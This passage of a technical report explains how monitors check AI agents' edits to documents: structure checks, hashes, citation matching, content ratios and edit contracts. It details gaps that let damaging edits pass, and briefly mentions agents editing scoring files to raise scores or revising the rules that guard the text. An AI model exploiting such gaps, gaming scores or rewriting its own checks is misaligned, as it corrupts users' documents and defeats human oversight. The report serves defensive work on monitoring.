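The third premise is the most open to challenge, because checks are sometimes strict enough that every version they accept is a good one. If the manager asks for a new phone number and supplies it, the edit contract can require that number in the right place and every other character unchanged. A pass then proves that the rest of the text is intact. The argument therefore applies mainly to passages the agent has to rewrite. Even so, an edit in one place can change the meaning of an unchanged passage elsewhere. If the agent edits a definition in chapter 1 so that "staff" no longer includes part-time workers, every later rule about staff covers fewer people.

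In small formal tasks, a developer can also make the specification complete. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. A citation check can have the same flaw. The rule "every citation in the new version was in the old one" accepts a handbook with no citations at all. That rule is easy to fix, but nobody has a complete formal specification of the meaning of 10,000 words of prose.

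### When a necessary condition is useful

A check can correctly reject some edits without certifying that the rest are good. If every good edit satisfies a condition, any edit that fails it is not good. This works only if the condition is necessary for the specific request. Keeping every heading is necessary when the manager asks for spelling corrections, but not when the manager asks the agent to merge two chapters.

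The condition also has to fail often when real damage occurs. Lahiri describes measuring this by altering correct results and calculating the share of them that the specification then rejects. Lahiri calls this share completeness, and calls a specification sound if it accepts correct results. Soundness in this sense is closer to what Ligatti and colleagues call transparency. The alterations should resemble mistakes that people and models make.

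Suppose the company damages 100 good edits by removing a whole section from 60 and changing a figure in 40. The heading check rejects the 60 with missing sections. If the company instead removes a section from 20 and changes a figure in 80, the check rejects only 20. The second mix may be more realistic for strong models, which mostly corrupted content rather than deleting it in Laban and colleagues' experiments.

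Passing a check is still some evidence that an edit is good. Suppose that 10 of every 100 edits are destructive and that the check never rejects a good one. If it catches 60% of the destructive edits, 94 edits pass and 4 of them are destructive, so the risk falls from 10% to about 4.3%. If it catches only 20%, 98 edits pass and 8 of them are destructive, so the risk falls only to about 8.2%. These figures assume that the agent's mistakes do not depend on the checks, which may be false if the agent keeps retrying until an edit passes.

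Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection drawn from large Java projects. The bugs caught included some that Daikon, an older tool that infers invariants by observing programs as they run, had missed. Even at this catch rate, such checks are worth running if they rarely flag correct code, but the other seven in eight bugs would need a different check or a human reviewer.

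## Exact checks on structure and sources

The most useful exact checks for documents test structure and source integrity. A monitor can run these checks without interpreting the text and refuse any edit that fails one.

### Structure checks from weakest to strongest

The weakest check is whether the file parses, meaning that a program can read it by the rules of its format. If the handbook is a Word document, the monitor tries to open the new version with software that reads Word files. For code, the nearest equivalent is whether it compiles. This check catches a missing bracket or a file that breaks off halfway. But it would pass an edit that deletes 39 of the handbook's 40 sections, because a document with one section is still a valid Word file.

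Developers can get even this check wrong. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific papers. In the mode that automated systems use, LaTeX often produces a PDF even after a syntax error, so a monitor that only looks for a PDF would accept a broken manuscript. Yang's system also searches the compiler's log for fatal errors.

The next check is whether required fields exist. Suppose every chapter of the handbook must name an owner and a review date. The monitor checks for both, and can also test that the date is valid. If the agent changes the review date from 2027 to 2037, the edit passes because the field still exists and holds a valid date.

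A stronger check confirms that named units, such as headings, tables or database records, survive. Comparing names is stricter than comparing counts. If an agent deletes "Working alone" and adds "Working together", the handbook still has 40 headings, so it would pass a count but fail a comparison of names. Catching an agent that keeps the heading "Working alone" but cuts the three pages below it to one sentence also requires a length check.

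The strongest structure check tests whether links and formulas still resolve. *LEDGER* (2026), which covers agents that edit long documents, checks that a reference such as "see Section 4" still leads to an existing section, and has a separate validator for section numbering. If the agent deletes the handbook's section 4, on overtime, the reference to it fails the check. If the agent inserts a new section before it, overtime becomes section 5, and the reference leads to the wrong section but still passes because a section 4 exists. The monitor could catch this by recording the title of the section each reference leads to in the baseline version and requiring the same title after the edit.

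Formulas have a similar weakness. Suppose the handbook comes with a spreadsheet whose last cell adds up twelve months of travel costs. If the agent replaces the formula with its current result, the sheet looks the same until someone changes a monthly figure. Requiring the cell to contain a formula would catch this, but would miss a formula that now adds up only eleven months.

### How DocOps checks documents

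*DocOps*, a benchmark from July 2026, applies checks of all these kinds to Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. Each of its 210 tasks has its own verifier, a program that inspects the finished file using three types of test:

- Structural predicates test the form of the file, such as whether formulas work and headings have the right levels.
- Linguistic anchors look for keywords that a correct text would contain, leaving the agent free to choose the rest of the wording.
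- Preservation predicates test whether material outside the request is intact, such as the other worksheets in a spreadsheet.

The verifiers inspect the files' underlying structure. An agent can imitate a PowerPoint table by laying text boxes over a slide, so one verifier checks for a real table object. In a PDF task, the verifier checks the page order and the bookmark tree. In one Excel task, the verifier checks that two cells contain formulas of a suitable type, then recomputes the totals, which must be 9,125 for maintenance and 3,385 for operations.

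The researchers designed each task, so they knew the correct totals in the last example and could write them into the verifier. A monitor in ordinary use has no correct answer to check against when a manager sends the agent a new request. The preservation predicates are the easiest to reuse because their expected values can come from the baseline version, but someone still has to specify which parts of the file should stay unchanged.

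The researchers tested the verifiers by damaging each of 36 known-good outputs in five ways. The verifiers detected 174 of the 180 planted violations (96.7%).

| Planted violation | Detected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Wrong content in the requested change | 35 |
| Damaged structure | 33 |
| Damage outside the requested change | 34 |
| Output file deleted | 36 |
| File corrupted so that it no longer parses | 36 |

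Almost any monitor would detect a missing or unreadable file, and those two rows make up 72 of the 180 cases. In the other 108 cases, the verifiers detected 102 violations, or about 94%. At least one of the six misses was a harmless change to how a worksheet appears on screen.

The researchers also compared the verifiers with a human auditor on 128 real agent outputs. The auditor, a doctoral student with experience in document operations, reached the same verdict in 122 cases (95.3%). In three cases, the verifier passed a file that the auditor failed. In one of them, the agent had put the slides in the right order but had also changed the presentation's dimensions, which no predicate covered. In the other three, the verifier failed a file that the auditor passed. In one of those, the agent had correctly removed a blank page, but the verifier expected the file to store the page break in a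 particular way.

This agreement rate does not measure the share of bad edits the verifiers catch, because that share depends on how many outputs were bad. Three wrong passes would be 5% of 60 bad outputs but half of six. The rate is still better evidence than the tests with planted damage, because the agents made these errors themselves.

The best combination, GPT-5.5 working in OpenAI's Codex harness with written guidance on document formats, passed only 67.1% of the tasks. Spreadsheets had the highest average pass rate on single edits but the lowest on long tasks within one file, at 5.8%. The researchers attribute the low rate to dependencies among formulas, cell references and hidden settings, which can spread one local error through the workbook.

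Some of the failures were what *DocOps* calls destructive editing, where the output breaks formulas, validation rules, heading levels, tables or bookmarks while making the requested change. In one case, a PowerPoint table looked repaired on the slide, but the agent had not correctly updated the underlying table. Destructive editing was common, but the most frequent pattern was a plausible output that broke a specific condition of the task, such as a typed number where the task required a formula.

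### Counting entries and bullet points

A structure check can also work without knowing the right answer, by counting units before and after an edit. *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) uses this method in a system that rewrites résumés to suit a job advertisement. Language models tend to condense text as they rewrite it, so a job with eight bullet points may come back with four or five, and the most distinctive achievements may be replaced by a general summary.

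Before rewriting, the system records a structural signature for the résumé *R*:

Sig(*R*) = (|*E*|, {|*bᵢ*|})

Here |*E*| is the number of jobs and |*bᵢ*| is the number of bullet points under job *i*. The rewritten résumé, with |*E′*| jobs and |*b′ᵢ*| bullet points under each, must satisfy two conditions:

|*E′*| ≥ |*E*| and |*b′ᵢ*| ≥ |*bᵢ*| − 1 for every job

For a résumé with two jobs that have six and five bullet points, the rewrite must have at least two jobs, with at least five and four bullet points respectively. The tolerance of one lets the model merge two overlapping points, but it also lets the model drop one point from every job. Under the same rule, an agent could remove one of the eleven exceptions from the handbook's sick-pay policy.

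If the rewrite fails, the system tries again with a prompt that lists the exact number of bullet points each job needs. After three failed attempts, a program merges the model's best attempt with the original. It restores any missing job, and if a job has too few bullet points, it appends points from the original list, starting at the position where the new list ends.

This merge restores only the number of bullet points, so it can still drop one, although Indukuri and Agrawal write that it cannot. Suppose a job had points A, B, C, D and E, and the model returns rewritten versions of A, C and E. The new list has three points, so the program appends the fourth and fifth originals, D and E. The result has five points, but E appears twice and B is gone. To prevent this, the system would have to give each original point an identifier and track which points the rewrite covers.

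The experiments barely test the counting layer. Indukuri and Agrawal ran three models on 25 synthetic résumés, and with GPT-4.1-nano their system cut detected errors from 2.48 to 0.12 per résumé. Almost none of this reduction came from counting, because the models had no structural losses to prevent even without defenses. The detector used the same tolerance as the defense, so it would not have recorded the loss of a single point from a job. When the researchers switched the layers on one at a time in an ablation, they detected one structural loss before adding the counting layer and none after, but one case is too few to show that the layer works.

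### Protecting the original files

Source integrity first requires that the original files stay unaltered. The simplest protection is read-only access. Monitors can also compare file hashes, typically computed with SHA-256, a standard method with no known practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

It makes sense to combine hashes with read-only access because permissions can have gaps. The script that reportedly deleted 48,218 files reached them through links in a folder the agent was allowed to clear. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for verifying the work of agents that operate computers, restricts its own verifier to a fixed list of commands and still compares a hash of the verifier's targets before and after it runs.

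Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, protect files in a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning research. The agents try to improve existing programs on 18 tasks. An agent that could edit the scoring script or the data could raise its score without improving anything, so each task has a list of files the agent may change, and everything else is off limits. Three layers enforce this:

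- Before a patch runs, a program scans it for dangerous commands.
- While the code runs, the project's version history is read-only, so the code cannot alter the record of earlier versions.
- Afterwards, an integrity check confirms that every protected file and the version history are intact.

If any layer detects a problem, the benchmark records a violation and rolls the change back. The last layer is useful because running code can do things that are hard to see by reading it. This protects only the files outside the list, so the same arrangement would keep the employment contract safe but would not stop the agent from misquoting it in the handbook.

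Hashes also need a trustworthy record to compare with. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores hashes of coding agents' configuration files and stamps the record with a key kept on the same machine. The paper acknowledges that this detects accidents but not forgery, because a hostile program running under the same user account could read the key and produce a valid stamp. For the same reason, a person or a separate program, not the agent, should record the new hash when the company replaces its insurance policy.

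Because a hash depends on every byte, it can also raise false alarms. If payroll software exports a table again and writes 34 as 34.0, the hash changes even though the value is the same. *Same Data, Different Bytes* (Gao and Clark, 2026) addresses this by converting data to a standard form before hashing it. The conversion ignores differences in number format, such as 34 and 34.0, and in the order of named fields, but a changed value, a reordered list or a number turned into text still gives a different hash.

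Six models had to decide whether to accept copies of 36 datasets, using either an ordinary checksum or a standardized hash. With the checksum, the models correctly accepted only 28.5% of the harmless re-encodings, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none. With the standardized hash, they accepted 98.8%. They also rejected slightly more of the altered data, 97.4% compared with 93.8%. The researchers chose all the changes themselves, so the results do not show how often agents or software re-encode data in practice.

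Standardizing is safe only if the differences it ignores are unimportant. Gao and Clark note that the number of decimal places sometimes conveys a measurement's precision, in which case 21.5 and 21.500 are not equivalent. An ordinary hash is better for signed contracts and insurance policies, because nobody has a good reason to re-encode those files.

### Matching quotations, citations and figures

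Source integrity also covers the text that draws on the sources. Quotations are the easiest to check, because the monitor can search the source for the same words. Suppose the employment contract says, "Staff may not carry unused leave into the next year." An exact match requires the handbook to reproduce that sentence character for character. Developers often loosen this rule because it gives false alarms when the only difference is a line break or the shape of a quotation mark.

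In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of match to check quotations from medical guidelines. An exact match requires identical characters. A normalized match ignores small differences in capitals, symbols and formatting, and an elided match allows an ellipsis in the middle. Normalization made a large difference for some models. For example, nearly a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched only when these small differences were ignored.

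Allowing any ellipsis in a quotation is riskier. The agent could quote the contract as "Staff may … carry unused leave into the next year" when the contract forbids this, even though every remaining word is in the source in the right order. A safer rule would send quotations with an ellipsis to a person for review.

Fuzzy matching is looser still. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a research paper's ideas are, measures the similarity between a quotation and its source as 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching words or symbols and *T* is the total number in both texts. It accepts a quotation whose confidence score exceeds 0.6. A ten-word quotation with "four days" in place of "four weeks" but no other errors has a similarity of 2 × 9 / 20 = 0.9, so it would pass a threshold anywhere near 0.6.

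An accurate quotation may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions and attach a quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one case, it advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start. Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the pages the model had read. When another model searched those pages for more quotations, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%.

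This study matched text exactly but used a language model to judge support. Although the model's judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators, they are weaker evidence than an exact match. A monitor can use exact matching to reject an altered quotation in the handbook, but a match does not show that the rest of the sentence is right.

The first check on a citation is whether its source exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that references invented by language models are correctly formatted and look almost the same as real ones. A format check doesn't catch them, so the monitor has to look up each reference. This is easy for the handbook, because all 60 citations should lead to files in one folder.

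Checking that a citation leads to the right passage is much harder. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, planted errors in citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited case or page. When Verma replaced the case with an unrelated one, the models detected 93% to 100% of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they detected 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page if it discussed the right topic. GPT-4o detected the most wrong pages in court opinions, but it also flagged 35% of the valid citations.

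These checks were inexact because the models were judging meaning. But if the handbook's sentence includes a quotation, the monitor can search the cited page for the quoted words. This would catch most wrong page numbers without judging the topic.

Figures need more care than quotations because the same number can appear in a source for different reasons. A simple check searches the cited document for each figure in the handbook, with its unit. If a spelling correction changes the notice period to "four days" and the contract never mentions four days, the check fails. But if the contract grants four days of bereavement leave, the wrong notice period passes. To prevent this, a person could link each important figure to a particular clause, so that the monitor compares the notice period only with the clause on notice. Linking every number in a 10,000-word handbook would be slow, but the company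 could link the figures for pay, leave and notice.

### Patches that must pass both kinds of check

Yang's PatchWrite combines a structure check with a source check. It is part of Solus, a commercial tool for writing research papers. The model receives the manuscript with numbered lines and proposes new text for up to 40 consecutive lines. The program compiles the result and searches the log for errors. It then tests whether every citation appears in the bibliography, an approved list or the current version, and whether every experimental number appears in the log of results. If a check fails, the program keeps the last good version.

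If the model's proposal breaks the format rules or fails a check, PatchWrite can fall back to rewriting a whole section so the job still finishes. This brings back the risk of changes to unrelated text.

Yang first tested the system with scripted edits. He planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short manuscripts, giving 192 cases. A script that imitated whole-section rewriting repaired every fault but also changed "12 layers" to "16 layers" in an unrelated sentence. The patches repaired the faults and left that sentence alone in all 192 cases. The difference was certain because Yang wrote the first script to make the extra change. The test illustrates the kind of damage that full rewrites can do but doesn't measure how often a model does it.

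The ablations have the same limitation. With the source check off, the system accepted a planted citation to an invented paper every time. The other ablation is labeled as having no compile check, which should let more edits through, but the system accepted none of its patches. Yang had put a deliberate error in these patches, so the result shows that PatchWrite rejects patches that do not compile.

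Yang then let two models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.6, write their own repairs for the same planted faults. At first, Qwen's proposals succeeded in 75% of cases. All the failures occurred because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format did not allow. After Yang added an instruction to turn the line into a comment instead, the system accepted all 192 of Qwen's proposals. It accepted 87.5% of Kimi's.

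Across these three runs, the models produced 504 patches in the required format, and all passed both checks. The checks therefore blocked none of these repairs, but the runs do not measure how many bad edits the checks would stop. In one case, Qwen replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different claim in the same manuscript, and the check accepted it because the source was in the bibliography. An agent could make the same error in the handbook by citing the insurance policy for a rule on working hours.

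Logs from Solus contain errors that nobody planted. The source check failed in 45 of 157 records (28.7%), and all 118 problems were table numbers missing from the results log. Unmatched braces, which can stop a manuscript from compiling, appeared in 40 of 156 files. Yang, who is affiliated with Solus, points out that a missing number may be invented, or real but absent from an incomplete log, so some of the source-check failures could be false alarms.

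*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) provides a little more evidence from ordinary use. In its system, agents repeatedly edit another agent's prompt. Before a second model reviews an edit, a program applies it provisionally and checks that the prompt still parses and requires the same output format. The program also limits the number of changes and scans for forbidden instructions. In about 50 rounds of editing, the system's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The paper counts each as a prevented failure, but a limit on the number of changes can also reject good edits.

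## Checks on how much content survives

A file can keep all its headings and citations and still lose most of its text, so a monitor also needs to measure how much is left. The content ratio divides the size of the new version by the size of the old one. Size can be measured in characters, words or units such as records and bullet points, and the choice affects which losses show up. Suppose the handbook's 10,000 words come to 60,000 characters, and the agent removes 60 web addresses of 80 characters each. The handbook loses 8% of its characters but only 0.6% of its words, because a program that splits text at spaces counts each address as one word. Characters are the safer measure for Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words.

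Counting units such as exceptions exposes small but important losses better than counting words. If the agent drops two of the eleven exceptions in the sick-pay policy, about 50 words, the ratio by words is 0.995, while the ratio by exceptions is 9/11, or about 0.82. But the monitor must detect each exception, which is easy if each one is a bullet point and hard if they are scattered through a paragraph.

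A monitor can also calculate the ratio for each section. If the agent cuts "Working alone" from 1,000 words to 20, the handbook's ratio is 0.902, but the section's is 0.02. Very short sections need a looser limit, since removing ten words from a 40-word section lowers its ratio to 0.75.

### Setting a floor and a ceiling

A floor is the lowest ratio the monitor accepts, and a ceiling is the highest. The floor catches large deletions, and the ceiling catches duplication. For example, if an agent pastes its rewritten handbook below the old one, the ratio rises to 2.

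Some deletions are so large that almost any floor would stop them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept notes on using a set of everyday apps and rewrote them in full after each step. At step 60, the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, a ratio of about 0.007, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. To prevent this, the paper's system replaces full rewrites with small updates, which an ordinary program merges into notes stored as separate entries, each with its own identifier.

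Ordinary edits make the floor harder to choose. Suppose the company sets a floor of 0.8, and a manager asks the agent to cut the handbook from 10,000 words to 6,000. The agent does this well, but the ratio is 0.6, so the monitor flags the edit. Lowering the floor to 0.5 would prevent this false alarm, but it would also let through a "tidying" edit in which the agent removes 4,000 words without being asked. The two edits have the same ratio, so no single floor can separate them.

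It helps to set separate limits for each kind of request. For a cut to 6,000 words, the floor could be 0.55 and the ceiling 0.65. For spelling corrections, the company could look at past edits that people accepted and, if nearly all had ratios between 0.995 and 1.005, allow anything from 0.99 to 1.01. Limits inferred from past edits are learned checks, so a failure better justifies a warning than a refusal. A check based on a length the manager stated is exact.

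A floor or ceiling on the ratio can't catch an edit that leaves the length unchanged. When the agent changes the notice period from "14 days" to "40 days", the handbook has as many characters, words and headings as before, so every version of the ratio is exactly 1.

A related measure does register replacement. *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of false positives in AI-text detection, uses an edit ratio to measure how heavily editors revised a document:

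edit ratio = (characters deleted + characters added) / original characters

If the agent replaces 12,000 of the handbook's 60,000 characters with new text of the same length, the content ratio is 1 but the edit ratio is 24,000 / 60,000 = 0.4. That is far too high for a spelling correction, so an upper limit on the edit ratio would catch the rewrite. The limit would not catch the new notice period, which changes at most four characters out of 60,000.

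### Gradual erosion

If each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next edit, a floor limits the loss from one edit but not the total. With a floor of 0.9, the agent can cut the handbook from 10,000 words to 9,000, then to 8,100, and so on. After 20 edits, all of which passed, the fraction left can be as low as

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 1,200 words. A stricter floor is not a practical solution. To guarantee that 90% of the text survives 20 edits, the floor would have to be the twentieth root of 0.9, about 0.995, and the agent could then remove only about 50 words at a time.

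This is the worst case, and real losses may follow a different pattern. In DELEGATE-52, most of the damage came from a few sudden failures, so a floor for each edit is still worth having. The monitor also needs to track the total loss across edits.

The monitor can keep the handbook as it was at the start and compare every later version with that baseline. A floor of 0.9 then means a 10,000-word handbook must stay at 9,000 words or more, however many edits the agent makes. But new text, whether useful or padding, can hide the loss of old text.

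A cumulative budget avoids this by adding up what the agent removes and ignoring what it adds. The company might allow the agent to remove 1,000 words before someone has to review its edits. But rewording a sentence also removes words, so harmless edits can use up the budget and trigger a review. The table compares the three rules on a handbook that starts with 10,000 words.

| What the agent does | Floor of 0.9 for each edit | Floor of 0.9 against a fixed baseline | Budget of 1,000 removed words |
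|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 20 edits, each removing 2% of the text | Accepts all 20, leaving about 6,700 words | Objects to the sixth | Objects to the sixth |
| Adds 3,000 words on remote work, then deletes 1,200 words of old rules | Accepts both | Accepts both | Objects to the deletion |
| Rewords 12 passages at a manager's request, replacing 100 words each time | Accepts all 12 | Accepts all 12 | Objects to the eleventh, a false alarm |

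A handbook changes over the years, and eventually even good versions will differ too much from the original. The company therefore has to reset the fixed baseline and the budget, and it should do so only when a person approves the current version. If the agent or the monitor could reset them automatically, erosion would start again.

*Experiment Conclusion*, a set of notes on editing with language models, recommends a similar division of labor. The model proposes complete candidate versions, a separate check compares each with the accepted version, and only a person can approve changes to the rules that protect the text. The notes contain no measurements, but the reasoning is sound, since a model that can revise the rules while it edits can change them to allow any edit.

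Approval works only if the person sees the total change. If a manager approves the handbook every month after looking only at the latest edit, the text can lose 10% between approvals and shrink to 28% of its original length (0.9¹²) in a year. The monitor should show the manager all the text removed since the last approval, and ideally since the original version.

Repeated rewriting can also degrade a text's meaning while barely changing its length. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 puzzles it could already solve. The model wrote notes on them and revised the notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles when it used the notes. When it wrote the notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. The researchers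 describe the damage as distortion, such as overly general rules, rather than the fading of old knowledge.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that agents' stored notes drift in timing and certainty as models rewrite them. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. The researchers then asked three models questions that needed the stored information, giving them a correct note, a distorted note or no note. Compared with the correct note, the distorted note raised the failure rate by 83.8 to 93 percentage points and having no note raised it by 92.8 to 99.5 points, so distortion did nearly as much harm as deletion. An agent could make the same mistake in the handbook by changing "the company plans to offer dental cover" to "the company offers dental cover". A cumulative limit on length would not detect this edit because it removes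 only two words.

### Deletion and corruption in DELEGATE-52

How much a content ratio can catch depends on whether agents tend to delete text or to get it wrong. Laban and colleagues measured this in 38 of DELEGATE-52's 52 domains, the ones where it makes sense to count a basic unit such as ingredients or ledger entries. If the original has *n* units, the reconstructed document has *n′*, and the similarity score is *s*, then:

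- coverage = min(*n′*/*n*, 1)
- loss from deletion = 1 − coverage
- loss from corruption = coverage − *s*

The losses from deletion and corruption add up to the total loss, 1 − *s*. Suppose a recipe starts with ten ingredients and ends with nine, and its score *s* is 0.6. Coverage is 0.9, so deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for the other 0.3.

Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the damage for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

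Applying these shares to the models' overall losses gives only a rough estimate, because the overall scores cover all 52 domains. GPT 4o lost about 85 points over 20 interactions, and about 60 of those points would be from deletion and 25 from corruption. Claude 4.6 Opus lost about 27 points, with about 6 or 7 from deletion and 20 from corruption. On this estimate, Claude 4.6 Opus deleted far less content than GPT 4o but corrupted nearly as much.

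Coverage is a content ratio in counted units, capped at 1, so the same figures indicate how much of the damage a count check could detect. That share falls as models improve. If a model drops three ingredients and invents three others, the count stays the same, and the formula treats the change as corruption rather than deletion. The formula therefore understates how much the models deleted, but a count check would miss those deletions too.

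Laban and colleagues checked the result by classifying individual failures. Deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o, a much smaller difference than in the first analysis. The second analysis counts failures regardless of size, so larger deletions by the weaker models could explain the discrepancy. In both analyses, corruption was the main problem for the strongest models tested, which date from early 2026.

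### When the length looks normal

A monitor could measure how similar the two versions are instead of how long they are. Laban and colleagues compared several general-purpose similarity measures with DELEGATE-52's own scores on 9,851 reconstructed documents. Some compare the text directly. The Levenshtein ratio is based on how many characters must change to turn one text into the other, and ROUGE-L on the longest sequence of words that both share. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning. The researchers also asked GPT 5.4 to rate how equivalent the two documents were from 0 to 100.

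They paid special attention to documents between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original length, because any method can easily detect an empty or truncated document. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the documents in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation with DELEGATE-52's score, length ratio 0.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 as judge | 0.474 |
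| Levenshtein ratio, ROUGE-L and a small embedding model | about 0.40 |
| BERTScore, which compares words in context | 0.284 |

On the full sample, GPT 5.4's correlation was 0.634, so part of that correlation came from documents that were obviously too short or too long. BERTScore was at a particular disadvantage because it processes only the first 512 tokens, and most of the documents had thousands.

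The measures also erred in different directions. Direct text comparison gave low scores to documents with harmless rewording, which would cause false alarms in a monitor. Embeddings and model judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, which a monitor would then miss. DELEGATE-52's own scores are also imperfect, which may explain some of the disagreement.

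About 47% of the sample had a length ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, but this is not the share of damaged documents that a length check would miss. The 47% includes documents with little or no damage. The researchers also chose up to ten documents from each domain at each of 20 score levels, so the sample's mix of light and heavy damage doesn't reflect how often each occurred in the experiment. Calculating a miss rate would require a sample of damaged edits in their natural proportions.

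Model judges also tend to miss omissions, which matters when choosing checks to combine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges could find errors in medical notes by comparing them with transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note had a correct version, and the researchers recorded how often a judge scored the flawed one lower. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing.

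A judge can miss deletions even when it has the original text for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models saw both versions of a document and were still much worse at detecting deletions than insertions. Counts detect deletions well, so a content ratio and a judge each catch some of what the other misses. The combination is weakest on small omissions, such as one allergy removed from a medical note or one exception from the handbook, because these hardly change the length and a judge may miss them too.

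Working from a list helped the judges. Fox and colleagues had a model write down the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This detected 24.6% of the flawed notes, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. When they put the same procedure into a single prompt, the model detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods still missed most omissions, but they show the value of checking named items one at a time instead of asking whether anything is missing.

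### Domain parsers

A domain parser is a program written for a certain type of document that breaks it into named parts. A second program can then compare the parts of the old version with those of the new, without a model's judgment. This comparison would catch a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter in a recipe, which leaves the content ratio unchanged.

Parsers take work to build, and Laban and colleagues needed one for each of their 52 domains. They used existing software where they could, such as a library that reads chess games, and added rules to ignore harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks. They then tested each scoring program by deleting parts of a document. If they removed 2 of 10 parts, the score had to fall to 0.8 or lower. They also ran real edits, inspected the lowest scores, and corrected the parser wherever it had rejected a good document over a formatting detail.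 AI agents did much of the routine work under a researcher's direction, which should make parsers easier to build. Finished parsers cost almost nothing to run, whereas the GPT 5.4 judge cost about $4 per 1,000 comparisons.

For office documents, the software already includes part of the parser. *WordEval* reads each file through Microsoft Word's own model, which represents paragraphs, lists, tables and fields as separate objects. If an agent types bullet characters in front of five lines instead of creating a list, the page looks right and the text is almost identical, but the check fails because Word's model contains no list. Alongside each check on the requested change, *WordEval* checks what should stay the same, such as the surrounding text, the number of paragraphs or the dimensions of a table.

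The DELEGATE-52 benchmark compares two documents that should be identical, so every difference in meaning is an error. A monitor instead compares the versions before and after an intended edit, so someone must also specify which parts should stay unchanged. Specifying this takes work even in a benchmark. *DocOps* notes that defining the scope of each edit and reviewing the files by hand makes such tasks slow to produce.

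The handbook has no standard format for its rules, so a full parser would be difficult to write. But a simple one could list every number with its unit and section. Before the edit, the list for the section on notice would contain "14 days", and afterwards it would contain "40 days". If the manager had asked only for spelling corrections, the monitor could refuse the edit. The list needs to include sections because otherwise the agent could swap two numbers between sections without changing the list.

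A parser checks only what its author thought to include. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that errors in other parts of a document go undetected, and that their method favors structured documents. For fiction, they had to use a separate method designed for creative writing. Their deletion test does not fully solve this, because a parser could detect every missing part and still miss a wrong value inside one. The handbook's list of numbers would have the same gap, because every number would still be in place if the agent dropped the "not" from the rule on carrying over unused leave.

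## Edit contracts and rules on actions

An invariant that applies to every edit can also forbid deletions that a manager requests. Suppose the company ends its car scheme and a manager tells the agent to remove the chapter "Company cars", which has 800 words, one heading and four citations. Even a correct edit would break the rules that all of the document's 40 headings and 60 citations must survive. The company could switch those rules off for this edit, but then they wouldn't stop the agent from also deleting the chapter on sick pay.

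An edit contract tied to the instruction avoids this problem. If *D* is the set of headings the manager asked the agent to remove, the heading rule becomes

Headings(*v*) \ *D* ⊆ Headings(*v′*)

meaning that every old heading survives except those in *D*. For this request, the contract would require the other 39 headings and the 56 citations in other chapters. It could also require the heading "Company cars" to be absent from the new version, which would catch an agent that returned the handbook unchanged.

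A contract like this can also be stricter than a fixed rule. A floor of 0.9 on the content ratio lets the agent remove any 1,000 of the handbook's 10,000 words, while the contract lets it remove only 800, all from one chapter.

Writing a contract for every request is difficult. A program can list the headings, but a person or a model has to work out which ones the manager wants removed. If a model takes "delete the old travel rules" to mean the whole chapter on travel, the contract will allow the wrong deletion, even if the monitor enforces it exactly. If the contract is too narrow, the monitor will block the edit the manager asked for.

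### What a RevGuard contract contains

*RevGuard* has language models write a contract for each instruction. It treats the edit as a transaction, a term from databases for a set of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. The contract has six parts:

*C* = (*v*, *R*, *W*, *A*, *B*, *P*)

- *v* is the baseline version, the state of the files when the agent read them.
- *R* and *W* are the read set and the write set, the files the agent may read and the files it may change.
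- *A* is the list of files that the finished edit may affect. Every file in *W* must also be in *A*.
- *B* is the line budget, the largest number of lines that may change.
- *P* is a set of exact fragments of text, each tied to a file, that must survive.

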